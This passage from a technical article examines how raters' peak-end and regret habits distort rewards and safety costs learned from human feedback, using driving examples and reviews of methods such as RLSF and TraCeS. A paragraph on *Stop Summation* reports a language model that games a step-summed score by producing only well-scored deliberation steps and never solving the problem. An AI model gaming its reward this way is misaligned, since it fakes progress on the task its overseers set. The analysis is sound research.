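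Subtracting the value of the starting state helps only if it changes the raters' verdicts. When both clips in every pair start in the same state and chance plays no part, raters who subtract it and raters who don't give identical answers. What the program learns then depends on its design. If it can score only the state the agent reaches, as in Marklund and colleagues' proof, it learns state value from either kind of rater. Knox and colleagues instead used clips with varied starting points and scored each action in each state.

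Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions on the task that make it dangerous to confuse value with reward: high-reward states must be hard to visit often, and some state must be promising and easy to stay in but have a poor reward. If the courier found a new customer at every step, making deliveries would average about 33 points under the 5% mixture, and staying at the door only 0.7. Many safety problems probably meet both conditions, because the events people care about most are rare.

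This also makes more general theory less reassuring. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied programs that learn from people's demonstrations. They prove that a tiny error in the assumed model of the person can produce a huge error in the reward, but only in a contrived case. Under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In simulations, and with data from ten people landing a spacecraft in a video game, the reward became more accurate as the assumed model approached people's real behaviour.

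But Hong and colleagues bound the error in the reward, not how badly the agent behaves. They acknowledge that some environments magnify small errors in the reward. The courier's world is one of those environments. The error in the rater model is also not always small, since raters who add and peak-end raters usually give opposite answers about Drives 1 and 3.

Other theory suggests that the type of error matters as much as its size. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Skalse and Abate proved that a program learning from demonstrations can't tolerate any departure from perfect behaviour if it assumes the behaviour is perfect, but can tolerate a fairly wide range if it assumes a certain kind of noisy choice. The survey also covers research on programs that are wrong about which options a person had, which is the subject of *Choice Set Misspecification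 in Reward Inference* (2021). Some of these mistakes do great harm and others do none. A program that learns from regret could make such a mistake about whether a driver had time to stop.

### Fitting a sum to peak-end verdicts

Sums can reproduce the verdicts of regret raters exactly, but not those of raters who follow the peak-end rule. In an invented example of what goes wrong, calm steps score 0, dangerous steps score −4, every run ends calmly, and the rater gives equal weight to the worst moment and the last. The program fits a straight line to the verdicts by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error.

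| Dangerous steps in the run | Sum of moment scores | Peak-end verdict | Line fitted to the first two runs | Line fitted to all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.76 |
| 1 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −1.05 |
| 5 | −20 | −2 | −10 | −2.19 |

From the first two runs, the program learns a penalty of 2 for each dangerous step. Adding the run with five dangerous steps lowers the penalty to about 0.29, because that run's verdict is no worse than the verdict for the run with one. The exact figure depends on the method. If the fitted line must give a calm run a score of 0, the penalty is 0.46. If the program learns from unlimited comparisons between the three runs, using the logistic formula, the penalty is 0.24.

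Suppose engineers add a separate reward of 1 point for the time saved by each dangerous step. The agent drives safely if the penalty is 4 or 2, but takes every risk it can if the penalty is 0.29. More verdicts of the same kind won't correct this, because the rater isn't making random errors that average out. Adding runs with even more danger would lower the penalty further.

The position of the danger also affects the penalty. A run whose only dangerous step is the last one gets −4, like Drive 2, whereas a run with the same step in the middle gets −2. If the program can tell where in the trip the car is, it will learn that danger matters twice as much at the end. Since trips often end in car parks, it might learn that near misses are worse there than on a motorway. If it can't tell where in the trip the car is, it will learn some average of the two penalties.

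A calm ending therefore improves the rater's verdict. Adding a calm step after a dangerous one raises the verdict from −4 to −2, although the rater scores the calm step itself at 0. The program has to credit the 2 points to something, and the obvious candidate is whatever the car did after the danger, such as slowing down gently.

A wrong model of the rater can produce a reward that encourages an agent to cause danger. Suppose there are five runs: a calm one, two with a single dangerous step and two with five. In each pair, one run ends with the danger and the other ends calmly. The peak-end verdicts are 0 for the calm run, −4 for the two that end with danger and −2 for the two that recover. If the program fits a penalty for each dangerous step and a bonus for recovering, the penalty is 0.36 and the bonus 1.03. An agent trained on this reward gains 0.67 by causing one dangerous step and then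 recovering. With many more calm runs in the data, the penalty becomes 0.71 and the bonus 0.12, so doing this lowers the agent's reward. Developers who collect mostly clips of incidents are therefore more likely to have this problem than those who also include plenty of ordinary driving.

### Simulated raters with similar habits

Published simulations cover parts of the peak-end rule. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used several kinds of simulated rater to test two learning programs that assume raters sum the reward over a clip. The "myopic" rater gives the last step of a clip full weight and each earlier step 90% of the weight of the step after it. It would score Drive 1 at 3.6, Drive 2 at 1.5 and Drive 3 at 0. This ranks Drive 1 above Drive 2, as the peak-end rule does, but still puts Drive 3 last because the worst moment gets no extra weight.

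Lee and colleagues found that the programs often did badly with raters who made random errors. They don't single out the myopic rater, who attends mostly to the end, as a similar problem. But the tasks were walking, pressing a button and sweeping an object into place. A steady walk looks much the same at the end as in the middle, so a myopic rater may still judge it usefully. A drive with one dangerous second is a harder test, because the rater could overlook that second if it came early.

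*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with several biases. One was an "extremal" person, who put extra weight on the most intense moment by trying to make the best single moment as good as possible and ignoring the total. A program then inferred what these people wanted from their behaviour. When it wrongly assumed that they were rational apart from some noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had learned nothing and kept its initial guess. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength.

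These simulated people chose their own actions rather than rating anyone else's. The extremal person also seeks the best moment, whereas a safety rater would focus on the worst. Still, the result suggests that assuming the wrong combining rule can do more than add noise to the learned reward.

An assumption about timing can reverse what a program learns. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) considers what to infer when a person interrupts a robot. One hypothesis is that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse, so each moment was better than the ones after it. Another, inspired by the peak-end rule, is that the behaviour reached a high point and then got worse. If it was improving until the high point, the first hypothesis ranks the moments before that point in reverse.

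### Whether weight on the worst moment makes an agent safer

The peak-end rule may also make a learned reward safer, despite the dangers described so far. Raters who follow it don't let many small gains make up for a near miss with a pedestrian, and some of that caution remains when a program fits a summed reward to their judgements.

On the moment scores from the three drives, a faultless fast drive, with +1 at all ten steps, gets a peak-end verdict of 1. A program that assumes the verdict is the sum of the step rewards gives each good step only 0.1. Drive 1, with nine good steps and one brush, gets −1.5, so the program gives the brush a penalty of 2.4. It then takes 24 good steps to make up for one brush, whereas the rater's own moment scores imply 4. If the drives had a hundred steps, it would take 249.

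The next table repeats the calculation for ten-step drives that have more than one brush and end on a good step. The program learns from one kind of drive at a time, together with the faultless drive.

| Brushes in the drive | Learned penalty for each brush | Good steps needed to make up for one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 24 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 2.1 |

The extra caution shrinks as danger becomes more frequent. It disappears when half of the steps are dangerous, whatever the length of the drive, and beyond that point the learned reward is less cautious than the rater. Few real drives are dangerous that often, so on this calculation the bias usually helps.

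This result differs from the earlier example, in which the penalty was too small even for a single dangerous step, because the reward for speed comes from a different source. If the program learns that reward from the same verdicts as the penalty, the peak-end rule shrinks the gains from good driving even more than the penalty for danger. If engineers set the reward separately, only the penalty shrinks, and the agent takes too many risks. The bias is therefore more likely to help when people judge the run as a whole, and more likely to hurt when they judge only its safety and a separate reward covers the task.

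The argument also holds only if the rater notices the danger and treats it as the peak, even when the run includes an impressive manoeuvre. A car that needs 249 good steps to justify endangering a pedestrian once might also be too cautious, refusing to pull out at a busy junction, for example. Anyone who thinks −4 is too lenient a score for that danger may accept this.

There is some evidence from language models that attending to the worst step makes training more robust. *Stop Summation* (2025) concerns models that solve problems in several steps, with a separate program scoring each step. When training maximized the sum of the scores, the model learned to produce only steps of general deliberation, which scored well, and never solve the problem. The alternative is to value each step by the lowest score from that step onward. In the example examined, this made every step less likely, with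 the largest reduction at the first incorrect step.

This experiment changed how the training program combined scores, so it doesn't show what happens when a program assumes a sum but the raters attend to the worst moment. Taking the lowest score may also suit reasoning unusually well, since one wrong step can invalidate a solution. In driving, the method would share a weakness with the peak-end rule. If a car has equally bad brushes at steps 5 and 7, the lowest score from step 5 onward is −4 whether or not the car avoids the first brush. The agent therefore gains nothing by avoiding the first brush until it has learned to avoid the second.

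## Learning a safety cost from verdicts on whole runs

When raters follow the peak-end rule, the penalty for danger can end up too small if the reward for speed comes from a separate source. Much research on safe reinforcement learning uses this separation. Engineers write the reward for the task, and a program learns a cost function that scores how unsafe each step is.

### Why safety gets its own score

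In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent collects as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost within a limit. A common training method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, raising the weight while the agent is over the limit and lowering it while the agent is under. Engineers choose how much danger is acceptable instead of how many seconds of saved time are worth a near miss. Extra speed can't make up for breaking the limit, so small gains are less likely to outweigh a brief danger. But the limit usually applies to the average over many runs, so an agent with a limit of 1 can have a cost of 10 in one run out of ten if the other nine have zero cost.

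Chirra and colleagues give two practical reasons for keeping the cost separate from the reward. A reward for driving is easy to write, since it can be the time taken to arrive, but a good cost must account for every nearby vehicle and for what people consider safe. In their driving simulator, the reward already included a penalty of 100 for a collision, but an agent trained on that reward alone still drove unsafely. A separate cost can also be reused. They learned one from the runs of a simple rolling robot and used it to train a four-legged robot on the same task, with no new feedback. The four-legged robot stayed within the limit and did nearly as well as one trained on the true cost.

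The size of the learned cost matters when there is a limit on the total cost of a run. Suppose each dangerous step should cost 4 and the limit is 4, so the agent may take one dangerous step per run. If the program learns a cost of 0.29, as it did from peak-end verdicts in the earlier example, the same limit allows 13 dangerous steps.

Comparisons alone can't show whether either run is over the limit, so researchers also collect safe/unsafe labels. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit. They found that the standard logistic model, fitted to both kinds of verdict, underestimates the average cost because it scores disastrous runs only a little worse than bad ones. For example, if nine runs are 2 points under the limit and one is 30 over, the average is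 1.2 over. If the model scores the disastrous run as only 4 over, the estimated average is 1.4 under. In a robot navigation task with a limit of 20, an agent trained this way had a true cost of 27. When Li and colleagues changed the training to push the scores of unsafe runs further above the limit, the true cost fell to 18.5.

### One unsafe moment makes the segment unsafe

Chirra and colleagues' method, RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), relies on the rule that one unsafe moment makes a segment unsafe, so raters don't have to weigh moments against each other. Raters watch the whole run before labelling its segments. RLSF treats every step as either safe (cost 0) or unsafe (cost 1).

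Let p be the program's estimate of the probability that a step is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so the program multiplies:

P(segment marked safe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

When the program gives every step a p of 0 or 1, the product equals the lowest p, so the rule rates a segment by its worst step. Steps near the end get no extra weight, and a second dangerous step doesn't change the result.

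The usual loss for a segment marked safe is −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ), which causes no problems. For a segment marked unsafe, it is −log(1 − p₁p₂…pₙ), which fails when segments are long. Even if the program assigns each step a 99% probability of being safe, the product over 500 steps is only 0.7%. The program therefore already predicts that the segment is almost certainly unsafe, so the label provides almost no information about which step made it unsafe. When Chirra and colleagues tried to train with this loss, the adjustments quickly shrank to nothing or exploded.

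They replace the loss for unsafe segments with

−(log(1 − p₁) + … + log(1 − pₙ)).

The new loss would be correct if every step in an unsafe segment were unsafe, which is usually false. But it is still an upper bound on the original loss, because the chance that all the steps are unsafe can't be greater than the chance that at least one is. Reducing the new loss therefore lowers that bound.

The replacement gives each step the label of its segment, and the program learns to sort steps into safe and unsafe from labels that are partly wrong. Suppose a certain step occurs g times in segments marked safe and b times in segments marked unsafe. Its part of the loss is −g log p − b log(1 − p). This is lowest where g/p = b/(1 − p), which gives

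p = g / (g + b).

If the step occurs once per segment, p is the share of segments containing it that raters marked safe. RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if that share is below a half, and 0 otherwise.

### Why the errors should be cautious

If raters follow the instruction perfectly, an unsafe step never appears in a segment marked safe, so its g is 0 and its cost is always 1. The only possible mistake is to call a safe step unsafe, which happens when the step appears mostly in unsafe segments. For example, if a quiet road leads to a crossing and the agent crosses dangerously in 70 runs out of 100, the road also gets a cost of 1.

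The learned cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The proof holds only if the labelled segments include every step the agent might take. It also applies to the exact shares, which a neural network approximates in practice.

This caution reduces the agent's reward. When RLSF overestimates the cost of a place, the agent stays away and never collects the feedback that would correct the mistake. In the navigation task with a cost limit of 20, Li and colleagues found that the RLSF agent had a cost of only 8.2 but earned a reward of 5.8, while an agent that knew the true cost earned 23.5. On a harder task, the RLSF agent's reward was below zero.

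Chirra and colleagues report better results with their method, RLSF. On seven of 11 benchmark tasks, agents trained with it earned about 80% or more of the reward of the best agent that knew the true cost. But a script supplied all the labels, and it labelled whole runs only in tasks such as staying inside a boundary or under a speed limit. It labelled single steps in the obstacle tasks, because contact with an obstacle was so brief, and in driving, because an untrained agent was so unsafe that every long segment would have counted as unsafe. RLSF's success with long segments therefore comes from tasks without the brief dangers that are hardest to judge.

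### A dangerous crossing that raters forgive

The guarantee holds only if raters never mark a dangerous segment as safe. The instruction should help, but raters may not follow it perfectly. People often give extra weight to the end of an episode, so they might forgive a danger more readily if a long calm stretch follows it.

In this invented example, 100 otherwise safe segments each contain a dangerous crossing. Raters forgive 90% of the early crossings and 10% of the late ones.

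| Position of the crossing | Segments | Marked safe | Marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Late | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 42 |

Raters mark 58% of the segments safe, so RLSF gives the crossing a cost of zero and the agent can cross dangerously any number of times without penalty. Collecting 100,000 segments instead of 100 would give the same share. But if 40 of the 100 crossings came early in their segments and 60 came late, raters would mark only 42 segments safe and RLSF would give the crossing a cost of 1. The result depends on where the segments start and stop, although the crossing is equally dangerous in all of them.

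These rates of forgiveness are extreme. If raters forgave 30% of the early cases instead of 90%, they would pass only 22 of the 100 segments, and RLSF would still get the crossing right. The method therefore tolerates more rater error than its proof allows, provided raters pass a danger less than half the time. It is weakest when each segment is a whole run and the hazard is always near the start of the route, because there are then no late cases to offset the early ones.

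Chirra and colleagues point out that an underestimate of a place's cost normally gets corrected, because the agent visits the place and the rater marks it unsafe. At this crossing, however, further visits only add more segments marked safe.

Raters may also pass a dangerous segment because they didn't notice the danger. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and reported any hazard that needed an immediate response. When drivers were told after each clip whether they had been right, they missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards appeared in 4% of clips as when they appeared in 50%. The effect was much smaller without this feedback, which raters of artificial agents seldom get. Longer clips should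 also make hazards easier to spot. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners also tend to miss rare targets, and researchers have found this tendency hard to reduce. As training makes an agent safer, dangers become rarer, so raters may miss a larger share of them.

A stronger guarantee can be even more sensitive to labelling mistakes. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proves that its agent never takes an unsafe action, even during training, if it starts with one policy known to be safe and a set of candidate safety rules that includes the true one. The method collects safety labels for single actions and discards every candidate rule that disagrees with any label. One dangerous action wrongly labelled safe would therefore eliminate the true rule, whereas in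 RLSF other labels can outweigh a single mistake.

### Violations that later steps cannot undo

TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, assumes that once a run's bad behaviour exceeds the rater's unspoken tolerance, the run stays unacceptable however good its later steps are. For example, a run that is unacceptable after 20 steps is still unacceptable after 40.

After each step, the program estimates the probability that the run is still acceptable. The credit of a step is the new probability divided by the previous one. For example, if the probability in Drive 1 is 0.98 after step 4 and 0.49 after the brush with the pedestrian at step 5, step 5 has a credit of 0.5. If the probability then stays at 0.49 until the end, every later step has a credit of 1. Multiplying all the credits gives the probability for the whole run, which the program compares with the rater's label. No credit can exceed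 1, so the probability can never rise.

The product looks like RLSF's, but here a step's value depends on the steps before it. A neural network keeps a summary of the run so far, so a second brush can count for more than the first if it uses up the rater's tolerance. In Low and colleagues' tests, the blame tended to peak near the step where the hidden total crossed the limit. That step may be no more dangerous than earlier steps the rater tolerated.

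TraCeS calculates the cost as minus the natural logarithm of the credit, so a credit of 1 gives a cost of 0 and a credit of 0.5 gives a cost of 0.69. Engineers choose what share of runs should be acceptable, usually 90% in the experiments. For 90%, the limit on the average total cost is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Keeping to this limit ensures that the average estimated probability of a run being acceptable is at least 90%, but the limit is stricter than necessary. Suppose nine out of ten runs are certain to be acceptable and the other has a 1% chance. The average probability is 90.1%, which meets the target, but the average cost is 0.46, more than four times the limit.

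A rater swayed by a good ending violates the assumption behind TraCeS. On the peak-end rule with equal weights, Drive 1 scores −4 if it stops at step 5 and −1.5 if it runs to the end. If the rater passes anything above −2, the first half fails and the whole drive passes. TraCeS can't fit both labels, and its best fit gives each a probability of 50%. TraCeS then assigns the danger a total cost of 0.69. If the rater had failed the drive both times, the cost could have risen to 7 for a single step, the most TraCeS allows.

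TraCeS would handle the forgiven crossing differently from RLSF. Suppose each label covers a whole run with one crossing in it, and ignore discounting. If TraCeS can't distinguish early crossings from late ones, it learns a credit of 0.58 and a cost of 0.54 for each crossing. An agent with a cost limit of 0.105 could then cross dangerously in about one run in five, which is bad but better than what RLSF's zero cost would allow. But TraCeS keeps track of the run so far, so it may learn that raters pass 90% of early crossings and 10% of late ones. An early crossing would then cost 0.105, exactly the limit, and the agent could make one on every run. It would meet its target, since raters would accept 90% of its runs, but it would have learned to drive dangerously early in the run.

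### Twelve tasks and one human labeller

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks in which robots run or circle. Each step that breaks a speed limit or crosses a boundary adds 1 to the run's cost, and a run is acceptable if its total cost stays within 25. TraCeS received only labels from a script that checked the total every 5 or 20 steps, not the costs themselves or the limit of 25.

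TraCeS kept the average true cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, with averages from 11.3 to 24.7. A simpler program that learned a cost and a limit directly did so on only five. An agent given the true cost did so on seven, because the standard training method tends to make the cost swing back and forth around the limit. TraCeS earned less reward than that agent on 11 of the 12 tasks.

The script in effect simulated a rater who adds up the true costs without error, so its labels always satisfied the assumption that violations can't be undone. TraCeS also did worse when it received only one label at the end of each run, the usual form of a verdict on a whole run. With 5,000 such labels, its average cost exceeded the limit on two of four tasks and reached 51 on one.

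In the human study, a person watched a two-legged running robot and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. Low and colleagues trained each method three times, with 100 labelled runs each time. The labeller judged ten new runs from each trained robot without knowing which method had produced them. The robots trained with TraCeS stayed upright in 20 of 30 runs, compared with 15 for RLSF and 10 for the simpler program. With so few runs, the gap between TraCeS and RLSF could easily be due to chance. The labeller only had to spot a fall, so the study provides little evidence about how people weigh a brief danger against a calm ending.

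### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Low and colleagues also tested what happens when some labels are wrong. They flipped each label with a fixed probability, whatever the run contained, and trained on 1,000 labelled runs. The table shows the average true cost, which should not exceed 25.

| Task | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
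| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

TraCeS is reported to be robust to moderate noise, with costs near or below the limit on every task when up to 10% of labels are wrong. This is fair for three of the tasks, but on Hopper the cost was more than a third over the limit with only 5% of labels wrong. Results on Hopper also varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures are unreliable.

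All of these errors were random, which makes them comparatively easy to overcome. If a script flips 20% of labels at random, most verdicts on every kind of run are still correct, and more data makes the pattern clearer. But more data doesn't help if raters consistently forgive dangers that occur early in a run.

The overall error rate can hide this difference. Suppose the 100 segments with the dangerous crossing belong to a set of 1,000, and raters label the other 900 correctly. The 58 mistakes are 5.8% of all labels, but RLSF gives the crossing a cost of zero. If 20% of all labels were wrong at random, about 20 of the crossing segments would be marked safe, and RLSF would still give the crossing a cost of 1. A method can therefore look safe in a test with random errors at rates far above the 5.8% at which it fails here. Low and colleagues could run a more relevant test by having the same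 script mark runs as safe when the violation came early and the last stretch was clean.

Experiments with comparisons of simulated robots suggest that systematic errors are often, but not always, worse than random ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a program that looks for wrong labels by checking which ones conflict with its own predictions. With 10% of labels wrong, errors that depended on the content of the clips did more harm than random errors 83% of the time. In one running task with 30% of labels wrong, the robot scored 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they fell on the pairs where the program's predictions were least certain. But a walking robot scored 363 with random errors and 625 when the errors fell on pairs that differed most in the force applied at the joints. Presumably the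 program could detect that pattern and correct for it.

Systematic errors can be almost harmless. In the same study, a small vision-language model compared images of a pole balancing on a cart and gave the wrong answer 46% of the time. An agent trained on its answers still learned to balance the pole fairly well, but failed completely when the same proportion of errors was random. Most of the model's mistakes involved images that looked nearly the same, so choosing the wrong one did little damage. But raters who forgive a dangerous crossing make their mistakes on the steps where the cost function's accuracy matters most.

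## Asking differently, modelling the rater, or correcting the verdict

If raters consistently forgive a dangerous crossing because a calm stretch follows it, developers could change how they collect verdicts to make this less likely. For example, they could train raters or reword the question, both of which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried in the delivery game. Developers could also keep the verdicts as they are and have the learning program estimate how much each moment counted towards the verdict.

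### Letting raters watch again

Bewley and Lecue showed 62 people pairs of short videos side by side. The videos looped with no time limit, so people could rewatch every part of both runs. Bewley and Lecue hoped this would partly reduce peak-end effects, but they didn't compare it with a single viewing.

Looping a clip should mainly reduce the weight of the end, because it refreshes the rater's memory of the beginning. The last frame also runs straight into the first, so there is no clear ending. Looping should do less to reduce the weight of the worst moment, which is still the worst on every viewing. Many of Liersch and McKenzie's students judged by the peak and the end even with all the ratings in front of them.

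A second look may also help raters notice near misses. Bewley and Lecue warn that people may judge a run by something that nearly happened, which breaks the assumption that they judge it by adding up what did happen. Taking near misses into account would often be useful for safety.

Bewley and Lecue budgeted an hour for 600 comparisons, or about ten a minute. Anyone who kept to that pace had about six seconds for each pair of videos, so they can't have replayed them much. Replaying a five-minute drive would add five minutes to the comparison.

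### Labelling single steps

A rater who judges one step at a time doesn't have to combine those judgements into a verdict on the whole trajectory. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) use this approach in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, with a method called ReQueST. A program first learns from random behaviour how the world responds to actions. It then generates hypothetical trajectories, and the user labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe. This lets the user label unsafe events, such as a car crash, without anyone having to cause them in the real world.

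The program generates four kinds of run: runs whose labels it can't predict confidently, runs it predicts the user will like, runs it predicts the user will find unsafe, and runs unlike any it has shown before. The runs it predicts the user will like help catch mistakes. For example, if the program has wrongly learned to give a bonus for recovering from danger, it will generate a run full of dangers and recoveries, and the user can label the dangers unsafe.

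In a simple navigation task, ReQueST recognised every unsafe state and its agent never entered one, while agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. But the users were simulated, so the experiment did not measure how long real people would take or how often they would miss a danger.

The labels also don't show how much worse an unsafe step is than a good one. Engineers choose a number for each label, and the reward is the average of these numbers, weighted by each label's predicted probability. With +1 for good and −10 for unsafe, a step with a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being unsafe scores −2.3. With −2 for unsafe, the same step scores +0.1. Single-step labels remove the rater's way of combining moments, along with information about how much safety the rater would give up for speed.

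Chirra and colleagues also used single-step labels where danger was brief, but a script supplied the labels. A person would have to give a 200-step run 200 labels instead of one, which takes over three minutes even at one second per label. Some steps are also hard to judge without seeing what came before them.

### Scoring while watching

People can score many moments quickly if they do it live. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people who watched agents learn bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Each person gave a continuous score between −1 and 1, for five minutes in bowling and ten minutes in each of the other two games. At two scores a second, ten minutes produces about 1,200 scores.

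Ji and Chen took one evaluator's data and matched stretches of play that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 time steps apart, and the scores often differed widely. Most of the other evaluators also didn't reliably give similar scores to similar behaviour, although the problem was less obvious in bowling. Ji and Chen think that people raise their standards as the agent learns, rewarding wandering around at first and penalising it later.

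That needn't be a mistake, because someone who scores an agent against its usual performance should give the same behaviour a lower score once the agent has improved. Some earlier methods treat live feedback as roughly this kind of comparison. Slow reactions, like those of the listeners in the speech-quality experiments, could also explain part of the inconsistency.

Ji and Chen's first remedy is to compare scores only within the same five seconds. Ten scores give 45 pairs, and a difference of less than 5% of the range counts as a tie. With the 15 evaluators who did best on cognitive tests, this method trained better agents than predicting the raw scores in all three games. With all 50 evaluators, it did slightly worse than predicting the raw scores in the treasure hunt. The second remedy is to train a separate reward model for each evaluator and combine the 50 models' votes on every pair.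 This gave the best results in every game, and beat a reward designed by experts in the two games that had one. But it also required time from all 50 evaluators, more than eight hours in total for a ten-minute game.

The five-second window may be too short for a brief danger. If a rater takes ten seconds to react, the low score comes after the window has closed, and the program attributes it to whatever the car was doing by then. The pairs also record only which score was higher, so a near miss and a slight wobble can produce the same answer. Voting reduces the influence of individual quirks, but it won't correct the verdict if most people forgive an early danger.

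### Asking for a reason

Raters could also say why they prefer one run to another, for example whether they chose Drive 3 over Drive 1 because of the speed or the pedestrian. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons between runs of a simulated off-road robot, and for each one the rater also marked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". They trained a network to predict both the choice and the reasons, and added the network's reward to an ordinary task reward.

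Some versions also used smoothing, a penalty on large rewards and on sudden changes from one step to the next. Three annotators then compared the robots' runs without knowing how each robot had learned. The table gives the results when the human reward had the larger of the two weights tested.

| What the reward model learned from | Clearance from obstacles | Reached the goal safely | Preferred by annotators |
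|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 1.78 | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 2.01 | 68% | 67% |
| Choices, with smoothing | 2.05 | 82% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with smoothing | 2.18 | 73% | 80% |

Raters' reasons helped a great deal on their own, but smoothing helped at least as much and required no extra work from raters. With both, the robot stayed furthest from obstacles but reached the goal less often than with smoothing alone.

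Smoothing could be a problem when the danger is brief, because it favours spreading blame across steps. Suppose a ten-step clip should lose 4 points for one dangerous step in the middle. Taking all 4 points from that step makes the smoothing penalty about 32 times as large as taking 0.4 from every step, although the total loss is the same (ignoring discounting). Nayak and colleagues gave the penalty little weight, so enough varied verdicts could still outweigh it.

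A reason also applies to the whole clip. The reason "safe clearance" rules out a dislike of speed but doesn't show which moment the rater had in mind. An obvious next step would be to ask the rater to mark that moment. Nayak and colleagues don't report how long the comparisons took, though marking a reason probably adds only a few seconds to each.

### Learning how much each moment counts

Instead of changing the question, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed the preference model. Each step has a reward r and a weight w, and

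segment score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

The reward at a step can depend on everything in the clip up to that step, and its weight can depend on the whole clip. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average. For a peak-end rater, the program could put half the weight on the worst step and half on the last.

To calculate the weights, the network turns each step into a list of numbers and measures how well it matches every step in the clip. Steps that match well get more weight. The program adjusts the weights and the rewards together until the clip scores predict the raters' choices, so nobody has to label the important moments. It uses the same logistic formula and loss as the standard method.

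Kim and colleagues compared this method with the standard sum and with a model in which rewards depend on the past but all steps count equally. The table gives average scores for agents trained on the same human comparisons. The robot-arm figures are success rates.

| Tasks | Standard sum | Past matters, equal weights | Past matters, learned weights | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
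| Hopping and walking | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

The researchers gave all the verdicts themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per task. Giving them took ten minutes or less for most tasks and one to two hours for the longest, so learning the weights doesn't require an unusual amount of rater time.

The improvement may not come from the weights, because the equal-weight model also used a different kind of network. Kim's method did well even with a scripted rater that added up the true rewards, a case where unequal weights shouldn't be needed. Its success is therefore weak evidence that people weigh moments unequally.

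The weights themselves are more suggestive. Kim and colleagues show two runs of a four-legged robot in a maze. The weight jumps when the robot turns towards the goal in the successful run and when it flips over in the failed one. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but a rater might plausibly care about both moments.

With many raters, a single set of weights may average together people who judge differently. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, therefore trained four reward models together. The program weights each model separately for each clip, so the weights apply to ways of judging rather than to moments. In one hopping task, one model seemed to specialise in a stable gait and another in moving forward. With comparisons from 100 annotators, the average score on running and hopping tasks was 84, compared with 77 for a single model of the same kind. With ten annotators,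 the scores hardly differed.

But the program chooses the mixture from the clip alone, so it makes the same prediction for someone who judges a drive by its worst second as for someone who judges it by its average. A version that also took account of the rater could make a different prediction for each, though developers would then have to decide whose judgement the agent should follow.

### Bias or importance

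A large weight on a moment doesn't show why the rater cared about it. Turning towards the goal and flipping over both change how well the robot can still do. A rater who judges by regret or future prospects would therefore care about both, so the peak-end rule isn't needed to explain either jump.

We also can't separate a moment's weight from its reward using the verdicts, because only the product of the two affects the segment score. Two models can fit a peak-end rater's verdicts on the three drives perfectly and still assign different rewards to the brush with the pedestrian.

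| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Half on the worst step, half on the last | One-tenth on every step |
| Reward for a good step | +1 | +1 |
| Reward for the brush in Drive 1 | −4 | −24 |
| Reward for the brush in Drive 2 | −4 | −49 |
| Predicted verdicts on Drives 1, 2 and 3 | −1.5, −4, 0 | −1.5, −4, 0 |

Kim and colleagues train an agent on the rewards alone, without the weights. An agent trained on Model B would therefore be much more careful than one trained on Model A, although both models fit every verdict equally well. Collecting more verdicts wouldn't show which model is right, because the reward at the last step can depend on the whole clip. In the extreme case, that step alone could account for the entire verdict, however the rater reached it.

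Moving the same event to different points in a trajectory can reveal whether raters give too much weight to the end. If a near miss with a pedestrian lowers the verdict more at the end of a drive than in the middle, and is equally dangerous in both places, the difference probably comes from the rater's memory. This test can't show whether the extra weight raters give to the worst moment is a bias, because a rater may sincerely believe that one near miss matters more than nine pleasant seconds.

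### A good model can copy a bad rule

In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) still add up step rewards to score a run, but let each reward depend on a memory of the run so far. Multiple instance learning uses data in which groups of items are labelled but single items aren't. Here, each run is a group and its steps are the items. From one score per run, the program has to learn both the step rewards and what to keep in memory.

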